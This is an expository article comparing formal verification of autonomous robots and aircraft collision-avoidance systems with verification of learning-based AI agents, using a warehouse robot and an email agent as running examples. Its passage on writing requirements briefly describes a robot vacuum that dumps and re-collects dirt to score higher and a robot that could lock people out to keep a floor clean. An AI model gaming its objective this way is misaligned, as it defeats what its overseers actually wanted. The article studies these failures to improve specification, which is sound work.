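# Formal verification of learning-based AI systems compared with verification of autonomous robots

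## What is being verified, and the two kinds of system compared

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a formal specification under stated assumptions. A specification is a precise statement, in logic or mathematics, of what the system must or must not do. Chip designers use such proofs routinely, and programmers use the same tools to find bugs and security holes. Researchers have also applied them to autonomous robots because, as Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018) explain in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that such machines are correct or supply enough evidence to certify them. The newer question is whether proof can provide the same assurance for large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, and for the agents that companies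 build by connecting these models to tools.

Robots of the older kind are narrow autonomous machines that do a fixed kind of task in a bounded setting without a human operator. General learning-based AI is a trained model, or an agent built on one, that accepts open-ended tasks. Two imagined systems will serve as examples from here on. One is a wheeled robot that follows rules written by engineers and carries bins along the aisles of a warehouse where people also walk. The other is a language-model agent with access to somebody's mailbox and a command line. It reads messages, sends replies, and writes and runs small programs, on instructions as loose as "sort out my travel for next week".

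*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first published in 2015 and the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures, contrasted traditional software with AI. Programmers can judge ordinary software against a fixed and known model of the machine it runs on, whereas AI systems, especially robots, work in surroundings that their designers know only in part. Warehouses and roads are no more knowable today, but robots now serve as the tractable case because learning-based AI systems are even harder to verify. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion from the same period, raised the possibility that formal verification would be prohibitively expensive for the teams closest to building a superintelligence.

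### The three inputs and the form of the theorem

A verifier is a program that searches for a proof. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs it needs: a model of the system, S; a model of the environment, E; and the property to verify, Φ. The verifier returns "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E. Otherwise it returns "no", typically with a counterexample, a concrete run of the system that violates Φ. All three inputs must be in a mathematical form that some algorithm can process in a reasonable time.

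An engineer can specify S, E and Φ for the warehouse robot. S consists of the control rules and the physics of the wheels and brakes. E sets limits on how fast people walk, how slippery the floor gets and the scanner's range. Φ might be the requirement that the robot's speed is zero whenever it touches a person. A counterexample would be a run in which a worker steps out from behind a rack when the robot is too close to stop in time.

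For the email agent, S is a network with billions of numerical weights, plus the software that turns its output into sent messages and executed commands. E includes everyone who can write to the mailbox and every file and website that the agent's programs can reach. A first attempt at Φ might be that the agent never sends confidential information to anyone not entitled to it. That is a sensible instruction to a human assistant, but it is not a formula until somebody has defined "confidential" and "entitled" for every message that could arrive.

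Russell and colleagues give the general form of the theorem that a successful proof establishes: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Here φ stands for the assumptions in the model E, and ψ is the property Φ. They point out that a verified system can still behave badly, either because φ is false in the real world or because satisfying ψ does not rule out bad behavior.

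Aviation provides a real example of a false assumption. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large airliners must carry, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) reports an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 62 if both aircraft carry it and both crews follow its advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one obeyed an air traffic controller whose instruction conflicted with the TCAS advisory. The estimate comes from simulation and is not a theorem, but it also depends on assumptions, and the assumption that both crews follow the advice was false at Überlingen.

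A wrong requirement is harder to guard against. A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and sucks it up again satisfies the instruction to collect as much dirt as possible. No verifier can catch such an error, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against. A wrong requirement can also combine with a false assumption about the environment. Suppose the warehouse robot must stand still whenever a person is within two metres, and the proof assumes that no other vehicle uses the aisle. If a forklift enters the aisle while the robot is beside a worker, the robot stands still, as ψ requires, and blocks the worker's way out.

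There is also a gap between S, which is only a description of the system, and the system itself. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop of robotics and verification researchers, describes a robotic arm for grasping space debris. Some of its requirements appeared to be met in simulation, but experiments on a physical testbed ran into the limits of the hardware. The gap is wider for learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than written rules. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that even a proved property of a neural network gives practical assurance only once engineers have connected it to the requirements of the whole system.

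### Verification, validation and testing

Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, a chapter of a software-engineering textbook, define verification as a check of consistency between two descriptions, such as a program and its specification. Validation compares a description, or the running system, with what people actually need, so it always involves human judgement. Russell and colleagues express the same distinction with an old pair of questions: did I build the system right, and did I build the right system? For the warehouse robot, verification checks whether it ever touches someone while moving, and validation checks whether the staff can get any work done around a robot that halts each time somebody walks past.

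Testing means running the system on chosen cases and watching what happens. It can serve either purpose, but it seldom amounts to proof. Pezzè and Young give the example of a one-line program that adds two 32-bit integers. It has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, so testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years (their book gives 30,000 years because of an arithmetic error). Proof avoids running every test by reasoning about all inputs together, but it also has a limit. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt, and almost every interesting question about the behaviour of programs contains this problem. Every verification method therefore sometimes passes a faulty system, sometimes fails to pass a correct one, or handles only simple properties or a restricted class of programs.

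Suppose the warehouse robot drives at up to 2 metres per second with a light load and can brake at 2 m/s². With a heavy load it can brake at only 1 m/s², so its software limits it to 1 metre per second. The stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the braking rate. This gives 1 metre for the light load and half a metre for the heavy one, so the robot never needs more than 1 metre to stop.

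The verifier can use a simpler model that leaves out the link between load and speed, and allows any speed up to 2 metres per second with any braking rate from 1 to 2 m/s². This model is an over-approximation, which means it includes everything the robot can do and some things it cannot. The longest stopping distance in the model is 2²/(2 × 1), or 2 metres. If the scanner guarantees 2.5 metres of warning, the verifier proves that the robot always stops in time, and the proof covers the real robot because the model includes all of its behaviour. With 1.5 metres of warning, the robot is still safe, but the verifier cannot prove it and returns a counterexample, full speed with a heavy load, that can never occur. With 0.8 metres, the robot is dangerous and the verifier will not pass it.

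A verifier is sound if every property it proves is true, and complete if it proves every property that is true. The verifier in the example is sound but incomplete. Testing has the opposite weakness if the tester treats a run of passes as a verdict of "safe". It never labels a safe robot unsafe, since every failure it finds really happened, but it may label an unsafe robot safe. Soundness is usually the right requirement for safety claims, but insisting on it can lead to many false alarms. Seshia and colleagues expect that for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, an over-approximate model of the surroundings would produce too many false alarms for verification to be useful in practice.

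### Learned is not the same as general

The warehouse robot follows rules that engineers wrote and does one kind of job, while the email agent's behaviour comes from training and it attempts whatever task its user types. Both act without a person approving each step, so autonomy does not distinguish them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as distinct traits, and rates systems that have all three as the hardest to control. Two further cases help to distinguish learning from generality.

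| System | Where its behaviour comes from | Range of tasks | State of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Hand-written rules | Narrow | Engineers can write it as a formula |
| Neural aircraft collision-avoidance controller | Training | Narrow | Engineers can write it as a formula |
| Email agent | Training | Open-ended | Formulas for fragments only |
| Household robot driven by a foundation model | Training | Open-ended | Formulas for collisions and force, little else |

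Aircraft collision avoidance is close to a controlled experiment on learning, because the task has stayed much the same while the way of producing the behaviour has changed. TCAS runs on a large set of if-then rules. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that scores each possible advisory in each situation, and picks the one with the best score. For vertical manoeuvres, five quantities describe a situation: the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely apart horizontally. A computer calculated the table's entries by working backwards from the moment of collision, using a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave. The table takes up storage on board, so researchers have explored using neural networks to compress it, as Katz and colleagues describe. E and Φ need not change when a network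 replaces the table, so any new difficulty for the verifier comes from S.

Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, likens a neural network to a tangle of if-then-else statements that no person would write and that people cannot necessarily read. She adds that a proof about ordinary software typically covers all inputs, whereas a trained model is meant to work only on the kind of data expected in use, so someone has to specify that data, including data nobody has yet seen. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes rule-based systems as often more straightforward to verify than learned ones, but hand-written rules can also be hard to analyze. Engineers found that small changes to the TCAS rules could shift collision risk and alert rates in ways that were difficult to predict, and each change needed extensive analysis.

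Generality causes a different problem, because the correct Φ depends on the task. In Wing's example, the same image recogniser could be used to find cars on the road or to inspect them at the end of a production line. It should give the same answer whether or not a car has a dented door in the first job, but not in the second. A model that accepts any task therefore has no single Φ of this sort.

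A household robot that runs on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then used for many tasks, is a physical example of the same problem. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines physical safety as staying out of a set of unsafe physical states, the definition behind decades of robot verification. A robot that does any chore must also avoid serving peanuts to someone with an allergy or leaving a blanket on a heater. The paper argues that listing all such constraints is infeasible, and that even defining a state space that could express them is extremely hard. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm hits nothing, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. A check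 for collisions between the arm and the pitcher would pass that motion whether a neural network or a programmer had planned it.

Some evidence on how general the verification problems are comes from systems that use little learning. One example in the workshop report is Care-O-bot, a robot assistant that operates in a sensor-equipped test house and chooses its actions by rules. Researchers verified its decision-making by model checking, an automated search through the possible states of a model. The report lists two open problems for it, the variety of people with a stake in its behaviour and the changing home, neither of which concerns neural networks.

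*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, argues that builders of narrow AI systems had to define the task's boundaries, the data source and a performance measure to build them, which gave others something to inspect. An organisation that adopts a general-purpose model can skip these steps. The paper's claim that better design could not restore these conditions seems too strong, because a company can confine an agent to one job and write down what the job is. The Singapore Consensus also lists limits on generality among the available safety tools.

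Learning and generality both contribute to the large gap between what engineers can prove about the warehouse robot and what they can prove about the email agent. Better mathematics for neural networks would not close the gap alone, because even a hand-written email agent, supposing anyone could write one, would lack a definition of "confidential". Narrowing the task would not be enough either, since an agent that only files invoices, with a one-page requirement, may still run on the same billions of weights. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the difficulty to the "stochastic, NL-native nature" of language models (NL is natural language), which mixes the two causes. A hand-written program can also behave randomly, and the requirement is unwritten more because the requests are open-ended than because they are in English.

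The most general models are also very large, which makes them harder to verify. Zheng and colleagues report that applying formal verification directly to large foundation models raises severe problems of both scale and specification. Faster algorithms or smaller networks might ease the problem of scale, but they would not supply a missing specification.

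## How safety proofs for autonomous robots work

The warehouse robot's software makes a new decision many times a second, and between decisions the robot keeps rolling under the laws of motion. Engineers call a system that combines separate decisions with continuous movement a hybrid system. A safety proof has to account for both when the software chooses to speed up and how far the robot rolls before it stops. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) combines the software and the motion in one model, for wheeled robots much like the one in the warehouse.

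The researchers write the model as a hybrid program. Some lines set values, as in ordinary code, and others are differential equations that describe motion over time. A line can also leave a value open, for example "any acceleration up to A", and the proof must cover every value allowed. Their claims have the form F → [α]G, which means that if F holds at the start, G holds after every possible run of the program α. KeYmaera, the theorem prover they used, checks each step of the proof and finds many of the steps automatically.

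### A braking proof, step by step

The simplest case is a robot driving straight towards a wall at distance d. Its speed is v, its brakes slow it at a rate b, and it can accelerate at a rate of at most A. Its software makes a decision at least once every ε seconds. The distance d must always stay above zero.

At each decision the controller has three options. It may brake, whatever the situation. It may stay where it is, if it has already stopped. And it may accelerate, but only if

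d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

The first term is the stopping distance from the earlier warehouse example. The second accounts for the delay, because a robot that starts to accelerate may be unable to brake for up to ε seconds. Suppose v is 2 m/s, b is 2 m/s², A is 1 m/s² and ε is 0.1 seconds. In one cycle of acceleration, the robot covers 0.205 metres and reaches 2.1 m/s. It then needs another 1.1025 metres to stop. The total is about 1.31 metres, which matches the formula because the formula is this sum with the terms rearranged.

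A proof cannot check every future cycle individually, so Mitsch and colleagues use an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no cycle can make false. Their invariant is d > v²/(2b), which means that the robot still has room to stop. The test for accelerating is stricter than the invariant, to ensure that the invariant stays true.

The robot starts at rest and clear of the wall, so the invariant holds at the beginning. If the robot stays put, nothing changes. If it brakes for t seconds, it travels vt − bt²/2, and its stopping distance shrinks by the same amount, because (v − bt)²/(2b) equals v²/(2b) − (vt − bt²/2). Both sides of the inequality decrease equally, so it stays true.

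Acceleration is the dangerous option because the robot gets closer to the wall while its stopping distance grows. Both effects increase with time, so the worst moment is the end of the cycle, and the test allows acceleration only if there is enough room at that moment. Each option therefore preserves the invariant, so it holds after any number of cycles. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, d never reaches zero.

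If the programmer leaves out the delay, the proof fails in the accelerating case. Suppose the program lets the robot accelerate whenever d > v²/(2b). At 2 m/s and 1.05 metres from the wall, the robot passes this test and accelerates. A tenth of a second later, it has 0.845 metres left but needs 1.1025 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1 m/s even if it brakes at full force from then on.

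The full proof also covers robots that steer along curved paths on a plane. The exact solution for a curve contains sines and cosines, and a prover can't always decide arithmetic that includes them. Mitsch and colleagues therefore don't solve the equations, but prove that the robot stays inside a square whose size depends on how far it could have driven. This over-approximation can be larger than necessary. A robot that drives at 4 m/s around a circle 2 metres in circumference never gets more than 0.64 metres from where it started, but the square allows for 4 metres of travel in a second. A refined version of the theorem uses the distance to the circle and permits such manoeuvres.

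People supplied the invariants, and KeYmaera found 85% of the proof steps automatically. Because v, b, A and ε remain symbols, the theorem applies to both slow and fast robots. It also applies to any controller that accelerates only when the test permits it, however it picks its route.

### Moving obstacles and imperfect sensors

A robot cannot prevent all contact, because a person may walk into it while it stands in a corner. The warehouse robot was therefore required to be stationary whenever it touches a person. Mitsch and colleagues call this passive safety and prove it for obstacles that move in any direction at speeds up to V. The robot must allow for how far an obstacle could move towards it before the robot stops. With the numbers above, stopping takes up to 1.15 seconds, including the delay. A worker walking at 1.5 m/s covers 1.73 metres in that time, so the robot may accelerate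 only if the worker is more than about 3.03 metres away.

A robot can satisfy this requirement and still stop in front of a forklift that has no time to brake. A stronger property, passive friendly safety, also requires the robot to leave the obstacle enough room to react and stop. For a forklift that drives at 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and has a driver who takes a second to react, this adds 4 metres to the distance the robot must keep. The robot needs information about the forklift's brakes and driver to keep that distance, so the stronger guarantee depends on more assumptions.

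Sensor errors enter the formula in a similar way. If the robot's estimate of its own position can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the required distance grows by 10 centimetres. If the brakes may deliver only half their normal force, the basic stopping distance doubles. The model needs only the largest possible error, not how likely each error is.

These margins can make a robot very slow. Mitsch and colleagues calculate that one robot could approach a doorway with a quarter of a metre of clearance at up to 0.61 m/s if nothing else moves. If obstacles may move at 1 m/s, the limit drops to 0.12 m/s. Another robot could not go through the doorway, because although it had stronger brakes, its control cycle was slower and the obstacles around it were faster.

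A robot that never moves satisfies all of these safety properties, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove that their robots can reach a waypoint and cross an intersection. They must assume that the other vehicle at the intersection keeps moving at some minimum speed, because it could otherwise stop there and block the robot forever.

All of these theorems are about the model. They apply to a real robot only while its brakes deliver b, its software keeps to ε and nobody nearby moves faster than V. Software can check some of these conditions during operation. The robot's code must also match the model. Mitsch and colleagues cite another team that used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove that a C program correctly implements the navigation algorithm, but that team argued about the robot's motion only on paper. The two results complement each other, but neither verifies everything from the physics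 to the code.

### ACAS X and the limits of a proof about a real product

Mitsch and colleagues could choose a controller that suited their proof. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, was a harder case because its designers had optimised it for use in the air, not for verification. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with its development team to analyse it in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), and extended the work in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016).

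The event to avoid is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No system can always prevent one, since two aircraft may already be too close to avoid it. Jeannin and colleagues therefore asked in which positions each piece of advice is safe.

Suppose ACAS X tells a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then keeps climbing at least that fast. The weakest compliant response traces a curve followed by a straight line, and every other permitted response lies above it. Another aircraft is safe if it stays below or to the side of the danger zone around every point on that path. Jeannin and colleagues expressed this condition as a formula for each advisory and proved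 in KeYmaera that no near collision can occur in the model if the system issues only advice that satisfies the formula. Like the braking test, the formula checks all future motion using only the current state.

They then compared the formulas with the advice in the ACAS X table at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. For the later paper, this took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores.

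The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed and that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn. It also assumes that the system knows both positions exactly and that the pilot complies within a set delay. The proof covers only one intruder, which has no collision-avoidance system of its own. Jeannin and colleagues justify the straight-line assumption by noting that most planes fly straight most of the time, but encounters in which an aircraft turns also matter for safety.

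With a pilot delay of three seconds, the table's advice failed the safety formula at 2.3% of the grid points, about 15 billion, even though some other advisory would have passed. The remaining 97.7% includes points where no advisory would pass, so it is not a safety rate. The later paper also found about 15 billion failures, but these were among only the 196 billion grid points where no advisory was already in force, so the share is about 8%.

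Most of these counterexamples are probably not design errors. ACAS X avoids disturbing pilots too early and often strengthens its advice later, but in the first model, the pilot follows the initial advisory forever. The 2016 paper added a second kind of region, from which later advice can still prevent a near collision. The number of counterexamples then fell to between about 32 million and 900 million, depending on assumptions about the pilot.

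Some counterexamples exposed real faults. In one, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet above and 4,000 feet away, was descending at the same rate. Had the pilot kept climbing, the aircraft would have passed about 1,000 feet apart vertically. Instead, ACAS X advised the pilot not to climb, which levelled the aircraft off in the other's path and led to a near collision about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began to improve that part of the system. In other cases, ACAS X gave no advice when it should have. The developers' own simulations also independently revealed a similar do-not-climb fault, which the 2016 paper describes.

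Jeannin and colleagues proved that advice is safe if it satisfies their formulas, but they did not prove that ACAS X is safe. They describe their comparison of the formulas with the table as a thorough test, not a verification. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between grid points, so inside a cell it can give advice that appears at none of the cell's corners. The comparison also left out the system's corrections for nearby ground and for coordination with other aircraft. The formulas do not depend on the version of the table, so they can also be used to check the next one.

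### Checking the program that makes the decisions

A controller with three options is easy to write as a hybrid program, but this form is cumbersome for the much larger decision logic of a spacecraft that must choose between goals, respond to a broken valve and change its plans. Engineers often replace that logic with the assumption that the system may choose anything, but the verifier then reports dangers that the real program would avoid. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) instead keep the full decision logic and leave out the physics.

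In some designs for autonomous robots, one component controls the machine's movement and another, a rational agent, decides what to do. The agent is a program with beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry, such as "there is a person in this square", that the program adds to a list after a sensor reading. A plan is a rule for what to do given certain goals and beliefs.

Dennis and colleagues use model checking, which searches through a system's possible states and which other researchers applied to Care-O-bot. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) recounts that early attempts to check agents translated the agent's program into a language that an existing model checker could read. Dennis and colleagues instead run the program itself on a special version of Java that can return to an earlier point and try a different branch. This is slower,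 but it removes the risk that the translation differs from the program.

The checker feeds the agent every possible combination of sensor inputs, so nobody has to model how the world produces them. A conventional safety property is □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues instead prove □B¬bad, where B stands for "the agent believes", so the result is about the agent's list of beliefs and not directly about the world. For a rescue robot, they consider the property that if it believes it has found a trapped person, it will eventually either believe the person is free or intend to free them.

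This guarantee matches how people often judge human operators, though it may look weak. A pilot who follows the rules but is misled by a faulty instrument has not made a bad decision. Dennis and colleagues argue that the method is suited to checking whether an agent would make the same decision as a human operator, given the same information.

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) describes how Webster and colleagues used the same kind of checker to show that an agent flying a pilotless aircraft met requirements written for human pilots. One rule of the air is that two aircraft approaching head-on should each turn right.

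An agent might have three plans, in order of priority. It obeys any instruction from air traffic control. If there is none and it believes an aircraft is approaching head-on, it turns right. Otherwise, it follows its route. The specification requires the agent's next manoeuvre to be a right turn whenever it believes an aircraft is approaching head-on.

There are two possible inputs about the other aircraft (approaching head-on or not) and three from the controller (no instruction, turn left or turn right), so the checker tries six combinations at each step. When an aircraft is approaching head-on and the controller has ordered a left turn, the agent turns left, and the checker returns this case as a counterexample. The programmers then have to decide which rule takes priority. Much the same question arose in the fatal collision over Überlingen. If they give priority to the rule that requires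 a right turn, the checker finds no violation in any reachable state, so the property holds.

The proof does not establish that the agent's belief is true. If the camera software misclassifies the other aircraft as a cloud, "approaching head-on" never enters the list of beliefs, and the agent flies straight on even though the theorem is still correct. The proof also does not show that the turn is sharp enough to avoid a collision. Showing that requires a proof about motion, like those above.

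The number of cases can also grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 combinations at each step, and twenty give more than a million. Dennis and colleagues limit the number with a component that turns detailed measurements into simple statements, for example by replacing exact coordinates with "close enough to the planned position". The quality of the result depends partly on whether that component sets its thresholds correctly.

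### What researchers tried before and after 2018

Luckcuck and colleagues surveyed research published from 2007 to 2018, examining 156 papers and judging 63 to be in scope. The case studies include surgical robots, satellites, robot footballers, driverless cars and a household robot that sets a table, each with a fixed kind of task.

*A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019), a short companion to the survey, reports that model checkers were the most common tool. Theorem provers such as KeYmaera were much rarer, which the summary attributes to the expertise needed to use them. Models written for one tool often could not be used in another, and many projects had no formal link between the model and the final program. Developers also tended to see formal methods as a complicated extra step that delayed a product without adding to its value.

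Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions and reduced some of the labour. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), treat an encounter between aircraft as a game in which the intruder can make its own choices. Jeannin and colleagues had worked out their safe regions by hand, and *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) presents a method intended to generate such regions automatically from an object's shape and path. *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (2024) brings KeYmaera's logic into another theorem prover. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports on an F-16 jet equipped with control barrier functions, which serve a similar purpose to the braking invariant. Researchers have also turned to learned components, including neural versions of ACAS X. Apart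 from the work on learned components, these advances mostly strengthen proofs about machines whose task and physics engineers already understand.

### The design facts that make the proofs possible

These proofs succeed partly because of how engineers build robots. The ground-robot model has few state variables, mainly the robot's position, speed and direction and an obstacle's position and velocity. Even small models can be hard to verify. Jeannin and colleagues had 18 variables in their formulas and spent most of their proof effort simplifying the arithmetic. The email agent's state includes every message in the mailbox, every file its programs can open and the whole conversation so far. But some properties involve very little of this state. For example, a verifier needs only a counter and a clock to prove that the agent never sends more than 20 messages an hour.

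Robots also obey known physics, and a robot's speed and brakes determine its stopping distance whatever software it runs. The email agent has an advantage in one respect, because computers follow their rules more reliably than tyres grip a dusty floor. If the operating system works correctly, a program without permission to open a file cannot open it. But the agent also deals with people, and no equation limits what a stranger might write to it, whereas the robot's proof can assume that a worker walks no faster than V.

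Dennis and colleagues' method needs readable decision code, in which beliefs and plans appear as separate entries that a checker can inspect. Luckcuck recommends such code for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems. The email agent's choices come from billions of weights instead, which rules out this second method for the model itself, but not necessarily the first. The braking theorem covers any controller that respects the test, and Jeannin and colleagues did not need to understand why the ACAS X table gave particular advice. Someone who could write a similar test for the email agent's actions would not have to read its weights either, though for a requirement such as confidentiality, writing the test is the harder part.

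A layered architecture lets engineers verify one part at a time. Luckcuck suggests using learned components for jobs such as recognising objects and designing the rest of the system so that their errors do not spread. The Simplex architecture, for example, lets a simple, trusted controller take over from a complex one. In a basic email agent, a single network reads a message, interprets it and chooses what to do, so there is no separate decision-making component to verify. Developers can still add a layer, because ordinary software sends the mail in response to the network's output, and they can program that software to block a message.

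The braking proof also relies on a safe state. When the test for accelerating fails, the robot can always brake, and once it has stopped it can stay stopped. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, which helps explain why Jeannin and colleagues found more than 10 billion grid points at which no advisory satisfied their formulas. For the email agent, doing nothing is often safe, since a draft can wait. But if it stops halfway through a task, it may have booked a flight but no hotel. Developers could adapt the idea behind the braking invariant by allowing an action only if the agent can undo it afterwards, for instance letting it delete a file only while a backup exists. That would not work for sending a message, which the agent cannot undo once the recipient has read it.

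## Writing down what the system must do

The proofs about robots and aircraft all started from a requirement already stated in mathematical form. Engineers usually begin with a sentence in ordinary language, which they often turn into a formula using temporal logic. Temporal logic adds operators for time to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic.

Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that must visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2. In linear temporal logic, the instruction becomes

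◇street_5 ∧ □¬parking_lot_2.

The diamond means "eventually", the square means "always", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Names such as street_5 stand for atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each moment. Another operator, U, means "until". The formula □(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)) means that after each visit to street 5, the robot must keep out of the parking lot until it reaches house 4.

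For the warehouse robot, let v be its speed and d its distance in metres from the nearest person. Let "order" be true when somebody requests a bin, "delivered" when the bin arrives, and "clear" when the aisle has been empty of people for a minute. A full requirement could be

□(v > 0 → d ≥ 0.5) ∧ (□◇clear → □(order → ◇delivered)).

The first half requires the robot to be at least half a metre from everyone whenever it moves. This implies passive safety, the weaker requirement from the braking proofs. A parked robot would satisfy the first half, so the second half requires every order to lead to a delivery. Meeting this requirement depends on □◇clear, the assumption that the aisle keeps emptying. Without that assumption, a crowd could block the robot permanently, and no controller could satisfy both halves.

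"Eventually" sets no deadline, so a delivery would satisfy the formula however late it was. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) mentions two richer languages that engineers use for vehicles. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, such as "within 600 seconds". Signal temporal logic works on measured quantities and can score a run by how close it came to a violation. For example, if the robot never came closer than 0.7 metres to anyone while moving, it cleared the 0.5-metre limit by 0.2 metres.

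### Traffic rules as formulas

Lawmakers write for people who can fill in what a rule leaves out. German traffic law requires drivers to keep a distance that is "generally" large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned duties of this kind into a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their minimum distance between two cars that travel in the same direction is

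vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car drives at speed v, takes up to ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car drives at speed w and brakes no harder than B. The first three terms are the ground robot's stopping distance, delay included. The last is the distance that the front car covers while it brakes.

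Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, ρ is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car must then stay at least 56.5 metres behind. The two-second rule that human drivers learn would give 40 metres. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a car that is too close must brake until it has restored the distance or stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves the distance rule for cars that follow one another and for cars that approach head-on. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) explains that no collisions occur if every road user follows the whole set of rules.

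Turning the law into a formula requires choices that the law leaves open. The formula drops the word "generally", and an engineer has to pick a value for B. If B is too low, a front car with better brakes can slow down faster than the formula assumes. If B is too high, the gap grows until other drivers cut into it. Rules can also conflict, so a specification has to rank them. For example, Mobileye lets a car cross a lane line to avoid a crash, as long as it does not cause another.

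### Where robots already lack a formula

The warehouse requirement uses d, the distance to the nearest person, but a camera supplies only an array of numbers. Nobody has a formula that identifies the arrays that show a person, including one who is crouching or half hidden behind boxes. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification of such a recogniser could be. Engineers train a network for this job because they cannot write the rule. They could require the network to agree with 100,000 labelled photographs, but that requirement, though precise, would not cover any new photograph.

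The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt, an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, has a different problem, which does not depend on learning. Its requirement, to pick up as much dirt as possible, is easy to write as a formula but rewards the wrong behavior. In a room with 100 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans once scores 100, and a robot that cleans and dumps ten times scores 1,000. Russell and colleagues recommend basing the requirement on how clean the floor is. This removes the reason to dump dirt, but a robot able to lock the door could still keep the floor clean by keeping everyone out. They add that software engineers often find it harder to write a correct specification than to write correct code.

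### Specifying the whole system

Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers specify the behaviour of the whole system and leave the recogniser without an exact specification, which may be impossible to write without a definition of a pedestrian. They reason that the recogniser's labels matter only because of what the car then does. Engineers can describe what the car does without mentioning the recogniser, for instance by requiring a minimum distance from any object while the car moves.

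This argument works fairly well for a car, partly because the requirement covers "any object", so nobody has to define a person. The same wording would not work unchanged for the warehouse robot, which has to pick up bins and so needs a requirement that distinguishes them from people. The proposal also specifies only what to prove. The proof still needs some assumption about the recogniser, because a car cannot keep its distance from something it has not detected.

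For the email agent, the argument fails at the third step. The first two premises hold, because nobody can specify the network's replies word by word and the user cares more about the result than about the network's output. But the requirement on the whole system is then something like "do what the user wants and harm no one", which is the part that is hard to formalise. Moving from component to system replaced "pedestrian" with a distance in metres for the car, but it gives no such measurable quantity for the agent. A 6 a.m. flight may be exactly what one user meant by "sort out my travel" and a nuisance to another.

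Seshia and colleagues expect system-level specifications to be easier "in many if not most cases". *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) names email drafting among the tasks that are extremely hard to specify, and gives two reasons why some systems cannot easily be specified in full. Some tasks may need a formal description of more than a million lines of code, and for others, people cannot agree on what the description should be. Better tools might make long descriptions easier to handle, but they would not settle disagreements about what to specify.

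Robot requirements are also short because engineers have defined harm narrowly. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) note that system safety has for decades meant reducing physical harm to people, property and the environment, and that governments and researchers now want a wider definition for AI. An email agent has no body, so most of the harm it could do falls outside the older definition.

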